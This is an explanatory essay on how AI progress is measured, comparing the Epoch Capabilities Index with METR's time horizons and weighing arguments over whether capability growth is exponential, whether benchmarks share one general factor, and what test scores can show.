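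### The frontier from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

| Date | Model | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | fixed by definition |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | fixed by definition |
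| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 161 | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | |

The record rose by about 41 points in three and a half years. The rows from o1-mini to o3 are from a table by Epoch AI, which puts growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro's score is from an earlier edition by Epoch AI, and GPT-6 Astra's is from Epoch's September 2026 page on the model. ProPakistani reported Claude Fable 5's score. This table ends before GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

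The effect of a 14-point gain on a test score depends on the test's slope. If a model scores 50% on ARC-AGI, its successor a year later would score about 95%. On WeirdML, the same gain would raise the score from 50% to only about 75%.

Small leads on the index mean little. Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, but the intervals in the table are about 3 to 7 points wide. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by one point in less than a month.

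A model's score can also change after its release. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can slightly change the scores of others. OpenAI's o1, for instance, had 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch fixes the scores of the two reference models, and every other model's interval shows only how uncertain its score is relative to theirs.

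The scores in the last two rows are harder to compare because Epoch used 41 benchmarks in June 2026 and 59 by September. Some of the six-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra could therefore come from the new benchmarks. A fair comparison would use scores from the same edition.

### How much of the variation is one common ability?

A single index only makes sense if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Researchers can test this with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models, and then a second sum that best captures the differences that remain.

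*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies this to 19 models and five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The first component accounts for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 60% for the general factor in human intelligence tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95% for 23 cybersecurity tasks, but it covers only 10 models.

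In a larger analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one common factor explains a smaller share of the variation, 75%. Part of the difference may come from its use of factor analysis, which separates what benchmarks have in common from what is specific to each (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). By contrast, principal component analysis implicitly treats all variation as shared, even when a model loses marks only because of the answer format that one benchmark requires (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

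These percentages also depend on which models are in the sample. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, height, vocabulary and running speed would be correlated, mostly because older children have more of each. Among fifteen-year-olds, the correlations would be much weaker. Similarly, a sample that runs from small, old models to large, new ones will show a strong common factor almost regardless of what the tests measure. This makes the comparison with human intelligence tests less striking, because people in those studies usually differ far less in overall ability than these models do.

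There is much less agreement about the second dimension. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, it accounts for 7% of the variation and separates a grade-school mathematics test and a coding test from two tests of harder mathematics and science. The paper describes this as a contrast between execution and reasoning. But the first two tests are also easier, and percentage scores flatten near the maximum, so the second dimension may partly reflect how difficult the tests are.

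Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a different pattern in almost the same data Ho and colleagues used. Models at one end of his second dimension were good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because Claude models often had this profile. The five benchmarks in the other study could not have revealed this pattern because none of them tests vision.

A small second dimension matters much more when comparing current rivals than when comparing models released years apart. GPT-6 Astra is so far ahead of GPT-4 that no plausible mix of skills would reverse their order. But in late 2025 the top ten models were all within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress, so a company choosing a model for programming would learn more from coding tests than from the overall ranking. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering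 and cybersecurity, and a model can score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall.

### The index and the time horizon compared

| | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Data | scores on 59 benchmarks, many from other organisations | METR's own test runs |
| Coverage | mathematics, science, coding, vision, games, office work | mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
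| Models | 264 (September 2026) | 33 (January 2026) |
| Unit | points, set by two reference models | human working time |
| Source of difficulty | the models' scores | how long people take |

The index covers far more models and more kinds of work, and it costs little to produce because most of the testing has already been done. However, Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that they cover only part of the work that has economic value. Epoch also has less control over testing conditions, since outside scores come from different harnesses. Developers may also publish only the results that make their models look good. Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this selective reporting because they include both good and bad results.

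METR's unit is much easier to interpret than index points. A reader who has never heard of the measure can understand "two hours of skilled work", but needs other models' scores to make sense of 150 points. However, errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans can change the slope of the horizon trend, while a trend in benchmark scores would be unaffected.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their ability scores agree with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had measured, and checked it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation in log horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. When the index launched, each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to an increase of about five ECI points.

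METR's results were not among the 38 benchmarks in that study, so the agreement did not come from including them. Epoch has since made METR's time horizons one of the 59 inputs to the index. This probably has little effect on most models' scores, but the two measures are no longer fully independent.

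## The case for reading the long trend rather than the latest result

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are built very differently, but both show the best models improving fairly steadily for years at a time. Some people trust this trend more than any new result. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls them extrapolators and attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness".

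The best-known version of the argument is a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher known for the game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero. Many commentators were then calling AI a bubble. According to PPC Land, Schrittwieser compared them to the politicians and journalists of early 2020 who treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after the growth in Covid-19 cases had made it obvious.

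Suppose one person in 1,000 has caught a new illness and cases double every three days. Most people don't yet know anyone who is ill. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski points out in *Exponentially counterintuitive* that ten doublings multiply a number by about 1,000. With unchecked growth, everyone would therefore have caught the illness within a month. Anyone who judges the danger by the number of patients they can see will badly underestimate it, even if they count correctly.

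Schrittwieser thinks people make the same mistake about AI. They notice that a model can write a program but still makes errors, and conclude that AI will never do the job as well as a person. Or they try two successive models, notice little difference and conclude that progress has stopped. A model's errors show what it can't do today, but not how quickly models are improving. A model with a one-hour time horizon will fail at most tasks that take a person several days, whether horizons are doubling every seven months or have stopped growing.

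Schrittwieser measured the rate of improvement with two sets of charts. From METR's, he forecast that models would manage eight-hour tasks by mid-2026, and METR's estimates for early 2026 roughly bore this out. The other set came from GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals on samples of their work. In Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that METR's chart is remarkable for its roughly constant doubling time, since everyone already expects new models to be better than old ones.

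The comparison with Covid is good evidence that people misjudge exponential growth, but not that AI capability will keep growing exponentially. Epidemiologists knew that cases were doubling because each patient infected more than one other person. They therefore had good reason to extend the curve, and they also knew that growth would slow once there were fewer people left to infect. Nobody has an equally firm explanation of why task horizons double.

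### Amodei's smooth exponential

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that every few months people become convinced either that AI is "hitting a wall" or that some breakthrough will change everything. Throughout these swings, he writes, AI's cognitive abilities have increased smoothly. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls how hard it was to persuade policymakers of this, because AI seemed about as important as the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency if they looked only at what it could do at the time.

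Amodei also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he had not foreseen how far ahead coding would get (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). This is weaker evidence than a written forecast, because people tend to remember their expectations as closer to the outcome than they were, which is why Kucharski recommends writing predictions down. Amodei also runs a company whose value depends on continued progress.

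Another problem with the idea of smooth progress beneath noisy results is that if every disappointing year can be dismissed as noise, no result could count against the trend. Glenn Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, compares the idea to the way people have reinterpreted Moore's Law, the old rule about the growth of computer chips, to keep it alive. To make the trend testable, anyone extrapolating it needs to say how noisy the measurements are and how many bad results in a row would count against it.

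### Why ten noisy results are better than two

Suppose that AI ability doubles every four months and that a new leading model comes out every four months, so each model has twice the ability of the last. Suppose also that measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. About two-thirds of measurements will then fall between half and twice the true value.

Now compare two successive models. The true difference is one doubling, but both measurements contain errors, so the standard deviation of the measured difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 doublings. The probability that the newer model appears no better than the older one is

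P(no measured gain) = Φ(−1 / 1.41) ≈ 24%,

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

By symmetry, there is also a 24% chance that the newer model appears at least two doublings better, which is at least twice the real gain. So if people judged progress by each new release, they would see a stall about a quarter of the time and a large leap another quarter of the time, even though progress was steady. This is much like the swings in mood that Amodei describes.

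Ten models give a far better estimate. If we number them from 1 to 10 and fit a straight line to their measured abilities, the standard error of the slope is the measurement error divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances from the middle of the sequence:

standard error = 1 / √82.5 ≈ 0.11.

The fitted slope is therefore 1 ± 0.11 doublings per model. Within two standard errors, the doubling time is between about 3.3 and 5.1 months. These measurements are enough to estimate the pace of progress quite well, even though they could not reliably show whether one model was better than the last.

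One more result hardly changes the estimate. If an eleventh model comes in a full doubling below the line, so that it seems no better than the line's value for the tenth, many people would call the release a failure. But it lowers the slope only from 1 doubling per model to about 0.95, and the estimated doubling time rises from 4 months to about 4.2.

Actual releases are even harder to compare than this because they come closer together. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) reports that the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In the worked example, models released seven weeks apart would differ by only 0.4 doublings, and the newer one would appear no better about 39% of the time.

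All of this assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that the error for one model doesn't help predict the error for the next. An error shared by every measurement, such as a mistake in METR's task times that affects all lengths equally, does not average out, but it changes neither the slope nor the comparison between two models. METR runs its models on largely the same tasks, so some of its errors probably cancel when two models are compared, and neighbouring models may be easier to compare than their separate error ranges suggest.

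An error that grows over time is much worse. Suppose developers train each new model slightly more specifically for the kind of task in the test, and this adds a quarter of a doubling per model to measured ability. The fitted slope would be about 1.25 ± 0.11, or a doubling time of 3.2 months instead of 4. Adding more models would shrink the margin of error without correcting the slope.

A real change also takes longer to show up in a long trend. If the ninth and tenth models were no better than the eighth, the line through all ten would still rise by about 0.85 doublings per model, which is not clearly different from 1. After eight months without progress, someone extrapolating the trend could still report a doubling time of 4.7 months and see nothing unusual. People who watch the latest releases would raise many false alarms, but they would notice a real halt sooner.

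### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation. Its name invited comparison with the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-3 to GPT-4, and many people were disappointed. Five days later, the New Yorker published *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), which presented GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress on language models had stalled. Cal Newport, the computer scientist who wrote the article, told NPR that people had been promised a transformative technology and that GPT-5 "just wasn't that" (quoted in Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR's All Things Considered*). New Scientist and the Financial Times also raised the possibility of a slowdown.

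In *GPT-5 hot take*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus acknowledged good progress on many fronts but saw no giant leap, and noted that xAI's Grok 4 had beaten GPT-5 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page supports the comparison, listing 16% for Grok 4 and 10% for GPT-5. But the best score has since reached 96%, so a six-point gap near the bottom of the scale was a poor guide to later progress.

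Much of the disagreement about GPT-5 was over what to compare it with. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that critics compared it with rival models only a few months old, but had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* agrees that GPT-5 was not a great advance over its competitors, but considers it a great advance over GPT-4 as released in 2023.

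Obsolete also asked the New Scientist reporter which benchmarks showed a smaller improvement. He named MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and HumanEval, a coding test. GPT-3 scored 0% on HumanEval, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. Only 33 points remained after GPT-4, so GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's 67-point gain. On SWE-bench Verified, which still had plenty of room for improvement, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

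Time horizons allow a fairer comparison between model generations because they have no maximum. Epoch AI calculated how much the horizon grew in each step between generations and judged both steps consistent with the long-term trend. Dividing that growth by the time between releases gives the pace.

| Step | Months between releases | Growth in 50% horizon | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
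| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 36-fold | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 25-fold | 4.6 | 6.2 |

Obsolete described similar figures as a sign of a relative slowdown, but noted that GPT-5 had arrived after a shorter gap. Adjusted for that gap, the pace was slightly faster, although the difference is far too small to be meaningful.

GPT-5's gain over Grok 4, the previous record holder, was small but faster than the trend. GPT-5's horizon was first measured at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, according to LessWrong contributor tdko (2025). That is a 25% increase over a model only four weeks older, whereas a doubling time of seven months implies growth of about 10% in four weeks. In January 2026, METR revised GPT-5's horizon upward by 55%, which was more than the gap between the two models.

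The Epoch Capabilities Index shows much the same pattern. GPT-5 entered it in first place with 150 points, three ahead of Grok 4. Growth of 14 points a year from o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024 would give about 149 in August 2025. This is a check rather than a forecast, because Epoch calculated the growth rate later, partly from GPT-5 itself. In the same month as the gloomy headlines, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said that capabilities might recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend.

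In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford reports that his forecasting model had predicted a horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and he calls the result "very on-trend". But that interval also included the horizons of Grok 4 and of o3, OpenAI's model from April, so GPT-5 would have counted as on trend even if it had been no better than either. One noisy result is just as weak as evidence that the trend is intact as it is as evidence that progress has stalled.

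GPT-5 helped rule out a sudden acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by then, because companies were rapidly expanding *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Progress had sped up somewhat, but the whole speed-up could have been a one-off jump when o3 came out.

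He therefore expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years and revised his forecasts for AI that could fully automate AI research and development.

| Full automation of AI research | At the start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

After a year of slightly faster progress than usual, Greenblatt expected automation later than he had before. His earlier forecast had included a substantial chance of much faster progress, which the year's data made less likely. He also saw the data as evidence against the opposite possibility, that AI had reached the top of an S-curve soon after GPT-4. When a reader suggested that he was reading too much into a single model, Greenblatt replied that most of his update did not come from GPT-5. Its release was just a convenient moment to write up what he had learned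 from the year.

### What follows from a good fit

People who defend the trend often claim three things at once: that it summarises the past better than any single result, that it will continue, and that it leads to AI that can do almost everything people can. Amodei combines all three when he writes that if the exponential continues, AI must surpass humans at "essentially everything" within a few years, though he adds that it is not certain to continue. The claims need different evidence, and it is reasonable to accept one without the others.

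Averaging makes a line through many results less noisy than the latest result, provided that the errors don't drift over time. This supports a claim about the past trend, but it gives no reason to expect the next ten models to follow the same line.

Measurement noise is a minor problem for forecasts compared with the disagreement over whether growth will continue at the same pace. If the line in the worked example continued for another ten models, or 40 months, the uncertainty in the fit would be about 1.6 doublings by the end. A forecast of when AI would reach a given level would then typically be off by six or seven months.

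In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus uses the term "trillion pound baby fallacy" for the assumption that the trend will continue. A baby may double in weight in its first four months, but it won't keep doubling at that rate until it leaves for college. Weighing the baby more accurately would not help, because the mistake is about how babies grow. Likewise, a forecast for AI needs some account of what produces the growth and how long that can last. Greenblatt was not very confident about extending the trend for four years, partly because he expected growth in computing power to slow near the end of that period.

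Even if the trend continues, it measures only performance on particular tests. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise much of METR's work but object to using a chart of software tasks to predict performance on cognitive work in general. Wildeford argues that benchmarks may also make overall progress look faster than it is, because they favour well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, and reinforcement learning helps most on those tasks.

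Amodei's remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He told Patel that models already apply much of what they learn from checkable tasks to others, and he gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

Greenblatt's estimates show how much time the step from a test trend to broad ability can add to a forecast. If horizons doubled every 170 days, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability about four years after GPT-5. His central estimate was that AI would then need roughly two more years to do all the engineering work in AI research, and another three months to a year and a half to do the research as well. At least a third of the total of six to seven and a half years comes from his judgement about what the tests leave out.

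In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt explains why he was sceptical, though he too expected rapid progress to continue.

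## The case that "exponential" describes the scale, not the ability

Someone can accept that AI has improved quickly, and even expect it to keep improving at the same pace, but still object to calling the improvement exponential. Whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. If the same models improve in a straight line on another, equally defensible scale, then "exponential" describes the choice of scale at least as much as it describes AI.

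Percentage scores are the plainest example, because they cannot exceed 100% and an exponential curve has no upper limit. In early 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, fitted exponential curves to four benchmarks with a maximum of 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply on Substack, extended his curve for GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals. The curve stood at 87% on 5 March and doubled every 237 days, so it would pass 100% around 21 April and imply that by the summer AI would beat human experts 110% of the time.

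The ceiling makes that mistake easy to spot, but it is much harder to tell whether measures without a ceiling, such as METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), have the right kind of unit.

### What "twice as capable" would require

The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2, but in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Celsius and Fahrenheit are *interval scales*, on which equal differences mean equal amounts of warming, but ratios mean nothing because the zero is arbitrary. The Kelvin scale starts at the lowest possible temperature, which makes it a *ratio scale*. In kelvins the two temperatures are 293 and 283, so a day at 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than a day at 10°C, not twice as hot.

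Some numbers give only an order, like finishing places in a race. Suppose we know only that model B is better than A, and C is better than B. We could score A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. The scores 1, 2 and 4 would look exponential, and 1, 10 and 11 would look like a slowdown. All three sets of scores fit what we know equally well.

Calling the newest model the best requires only a ranking of models. Claiming that progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, and claiming that AI is twice as capable as it was last year also requires a true zero.

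*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) argues that most benchmarks give little more than a rough order. Lizka, a researcher at Forethought, compares their scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts of the picture and squeezes others. The three easier levels of FrontierMath contain 300 problems, so a rise from 30% to 50% means 60 more solved. We can't tell from the score alone whether models have become much better at mathematics or have learned one skill that lets them solve 60 similar problems.

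Sometimes even the ranking of two models is uncertain. One model might solve 60% of the easier problems and 5% of Tier 4, while another solves 40% of the easier problems and 20% of Tier 4. Which is better at mathematics depends on how much the hardest problems should count.

Lizka would therefore use such scores to rank models loosely and to record when AI can first do something, but not to claim that progress has slowed or that AI is halfway to superhuman coding. Combining many benchmarks may not help much, because people tend to create tests that separate the models available at the time. The tests therefore share the same distortions, and 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth only about three independent ones. Lizka admits to having no real background in statistics, and the figure of three is a guess, but the point about units doesn't depend on statistics.

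The ECI is the most serious attempt to solve this problem, but Epoch AI's claim that its scale is linear depends on the formula behind it. The formula assumes that the benchmarks follow S-curves that differ only in difficulty and slope. Nobody can check this assumption against ability itself. If the shapes of the curves could also vary freely between benchmarks, the scores could still rank models but would no longer determine the distances between them.

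IQ scores have the same weakness. Test designers scale the results to follow a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by convention. Both scales can still be useful. Any reasonable replacement for Epoch's curve would probably still show large gains since 2023, but it could easily change whether one year's gain looks slightly larger than the next year's.

### The same progress on two axes

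Epoch AI also warns that other things people care about need not rise in a straight line when the index does. Its example is the rule of thumb that five ECI points go with one doubling of METR's time horizon. As a formula, this is

horizon = h₀ × 2^((ECI − E₀) / 5),

where h₀ is the horizon of a model with an index score of E₀.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that the index is currently growing by 15 points a year. By the rule of thumb, this means the time horizon doubles three times a year, or once every four months. The table shows a year of frontier progress at this rate, starting from a hypothetical score of 150 points and a time horizon of 4 hours.

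| Month | ECI | Gain in points | Time horizon | Gain in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | | 4 hours | |
| 4 | 155 | 5 | 8 hours | 4 |
| 8 | 160 | 5 | 16 hours | 8 |
| 12 | 165 | 5 | 32 hours | 16 |

Each row describes a single model. For the same models and dates, a plot of the index shows linear progress, while a plot of the horizon in hours shows exponential progress.

The rule also roughly fits earlier years. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024, which converts to a doubling time of seven and a half months, close to METR's original estimate of just under seven.

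Five points per doubling is only a rough figure because it depends on METR's choice of tasks. GPT-5 scored 24.2 points more than GPT-4. On METR's original suite, GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as GPT-4's, or 5.2 points per doubling. On the newer suite it was 61 times as long, or 4.1 points per doubling. With the newer figure, 15 points a year would mean a doubling about every three months.

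Epoch AI does not specify whether the rule is for the 50% or the 80% horizon, but the difference may be small. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, fits a straight line between the logarithm of the horizon and Anthropic's own version of the index. From Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Mythos Preview, the predicted 50% horizon rises from 18.8 to 40.3 hours and the predicted 80% horizon from 2.6 to 5.5 hours, so both slightly more than double. METR could not have confirmed the 40-hour prediction at the time, because its longest task took 30 hours.

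### Does twice the time mean twice the difficulty?

Lizka accepts METR's time horizon as a natural unit, because an hour of work means something outside the test. Other critics do not exempt it. They suspect that the exponential comes from the way people slow down on hard tasks. Suppose that

log₂(time needed) = difficulty − ability.

Each extra unit of difficulty then doubles the time a given person needs, and each extra unit of ability halves it. Psychologists often model how long people take on test questions in roughly this way. A practised crossword solver might take ten minutes on a puzzle that takes a beginner two hours, but few people would call the solver twelve times as clever.

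If tasks that are one unit harder take people twice as long, an AI that gains one unit of ability every four months will double its horizon every four months, even though its ability rises in a straight line.

Treating hours as ability also leads to the odd conclusion that a single model update was a bigger advance than all the progress in computing before it. On METR's later figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had a horizon of 12 hours. The margins of error are wide, but the same conclusion follows for any quantity that more than doubles between two releases.

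This shows that horizon growth conflicts with ordinary ideas of ability, but not that it misdescribes AI. Ordinary impressions can be logarithmic too. For example, a sound seems to get louder in fairly even steps as its power multiplies, but the growth in power is still real.

METR's data do allow a narrower test. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. The two Berkeley statisticians used the formula

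log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t),

where t is the human time for the task, α reflects the model's ability, and β, which is the same for every model, sets how fast success falls as tasks get harder. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR in effect makes it a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a *spline*, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never slope downwards.

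A fuller version gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on the particular task and its family. It also accounts for repeated runs of the same task providing less information than independent runs would. When a model tried the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that the straight-line version would predict if the runs were independent.

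To compare the versions, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families and predicted the hidden results from the rest. Both flexible versions beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the models.

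The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in the flat stretch are about equally hard for AI on average, even though some take people 15 times as long as others. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart.

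An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the typical difficulty is 5.0 for a 3-minute task, 5.3 for a 30-minute task and 7.0 for a 5-hour task, and that models gain 0.5 units of ability a year. The first tenfold increase in the horizon would take about seven months and the second nearly three and a half years, even though models improve at the same pace throughout.

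A doubling of the horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability, so a constant doubling time does not prove steady improvement. But the critics can't treat the logarithm of the horizon as a measure of ability either, at least for horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted α, the models' estimated abilities, without converting them into time. After they chose a zero and a unit to match METR's chart, the abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. METR's straight-line method may therefore measure ability more accurately than it measures time.

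That result is the critics' best evidence. The straight line on METR's log chart very nearly plots estimated ability, and the exponential appears only when METR converts ability into minutes. But measuring α in log-odds is also a choice, and ability expressed as odds would still grow exponentially.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates do not use release dates, so the growth they found is not built into their method. They warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in their data. METR's newer and much longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, where a small gain in ability would sharply raise horizons, or a steep one, where steady progress would barely raise them.

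### Exponential resources, linear ability

Another version of the argument starts from what developers put into AI. Suppose that ability rises by a fixed amount b whenever resources R, such as computing power and research effort, grow tenfold:

ability = a + b log₁₀ R.

If resources grow tenfold every year, log₁₀ R rises by 1 and ability rises by b each year. Ability rises in a straight line because the returns are logarithmic and the resources grow exponentially.

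On this view, people are right that ability does not improve exponentially from one model to the next, but this does not mean AI has reached a plateau, because ability never grew exponentially. The view also implies that if growth in resources slows, progress will slow in proportion without stopping. If resources took three years to grow tenfold instead of one, a gain that now takes two years would take six.

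The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that each tenfold increase in *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) adds a fixed number of ECI points. Because this is an assumption, it is not independent evidence that returns are logarithmic.

Whether returns look logarithmic depends on the unit, as does whether progress looks exponential. Suppose a tenfold increase in resources added 15 points to the index. By the five-point rule, it would also make the time horizon eight times as long. Returns would seem to diminish sharply in index points but be almost proportional in hours. The argument therefore can't be used to decide which axis is right. Its useful part is the prediction that progress will depend on how long resources keep growing.

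### Working time as a unit people care about

Defenders of the exponential can accept most of this and reply that they are interested in work rather than ability. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and an hour is the same length whatever psychologists conclude about ability. Time also has a true zero, so "tasks that take people twice as long" has a plain meaning.

The reply is a successful defence of the claim that time horizons have grown exponentially. That claim does not depend on a theory of intelligence, and it would still be true if the underlying ability had risen linearly.

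Calling progress "only linear" gives no reason to expect any milestone later, because changing the axis does not change the forecast date. The model at the starting point in the table has 150 points and a 4-hour horizon. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, would take 5.4 doublings, which is between 21 and 22 months at one doubling every four months. The same gain is 27 points on the index, which takes just as long at 15 points a year.

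The reply gives much less support to the claim that AI is becoming exponentially more useful. People care about working time, but an AI model's value need not be proportional to its horizon. In an office where nearly every task takes under two hours, extending the horizon from 4 hours to 8 might make little difference, though greater reliability on short tasks could help a lot. If a job can't be split into pieces shorter than a month, many doublings might bring almost no benefit before one finally makes the model much more useful.

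Revenue may be a better measure of usefulness, since it reflects what customers will pay. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. This is close to the eightfold growth in horizons that the five-point rule gives, so at least one other practical result of AI progress has multiplied with each fixed gain on the index.

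Revenue is a loose guide to ability, however. Sales of a successful new product often grow exponentially at first, even if the product hardly improves. The AI Futures Project notes that revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the project expects growth to slow soon and uses a rate of five- to sevenfold a year in its forecasts.

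## The case that test scores, even combined, do not show general ability

Other critics doubt that the tests measure the right ability at all, which people arguing about units take for granted. A benchmark needs tasks that someone can describe completely, give to a stranger and score cheaply, and much human work does not fit that description. AI companies also train their models on such tasks, because any task with an automatic score can be used for reinforcement learning. An accurate trend line could therefore show scores rising smoothly for years, on dozens of benchmarks at once, while abilities that benchmarks leave out improved slowly or not at all.

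Psychologists call this a problem of *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. More data cannot solve it, because a test can give consistent results and still measure something else.

### A rating that only measured Go

Sceptics often illustrate the problem with board games. Chess and Go players have *Elo ratings*, calculated from who beats whom. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game:

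expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400)),

where d is the first player's lead in points. A player who is 400 points ahead should win about 91% of the time.

Elo ratings have no maximum, and they predict results between players who have never played each other. The rating of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, rose extremely fast in the mid-2010s. Anyone could have extended that trend to forecast that people would soon have no chance against it, but not to forecast when a computer would write a good essay, because AlphaGo could only play Go. Its successor AlphaZero also mastered chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but an average of its three ratings would still have measured only skill at board games.

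The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses nearly the same formula as Elo ratings. Elo rates a player against other players, while the ECI rates a model against benchmarks, but in both cases the log-odds of success depend on the difference between two numbers on one scale. Go ratings also share the index's best statistical features, its lack of a ceiling and its ability to predict missing scores.

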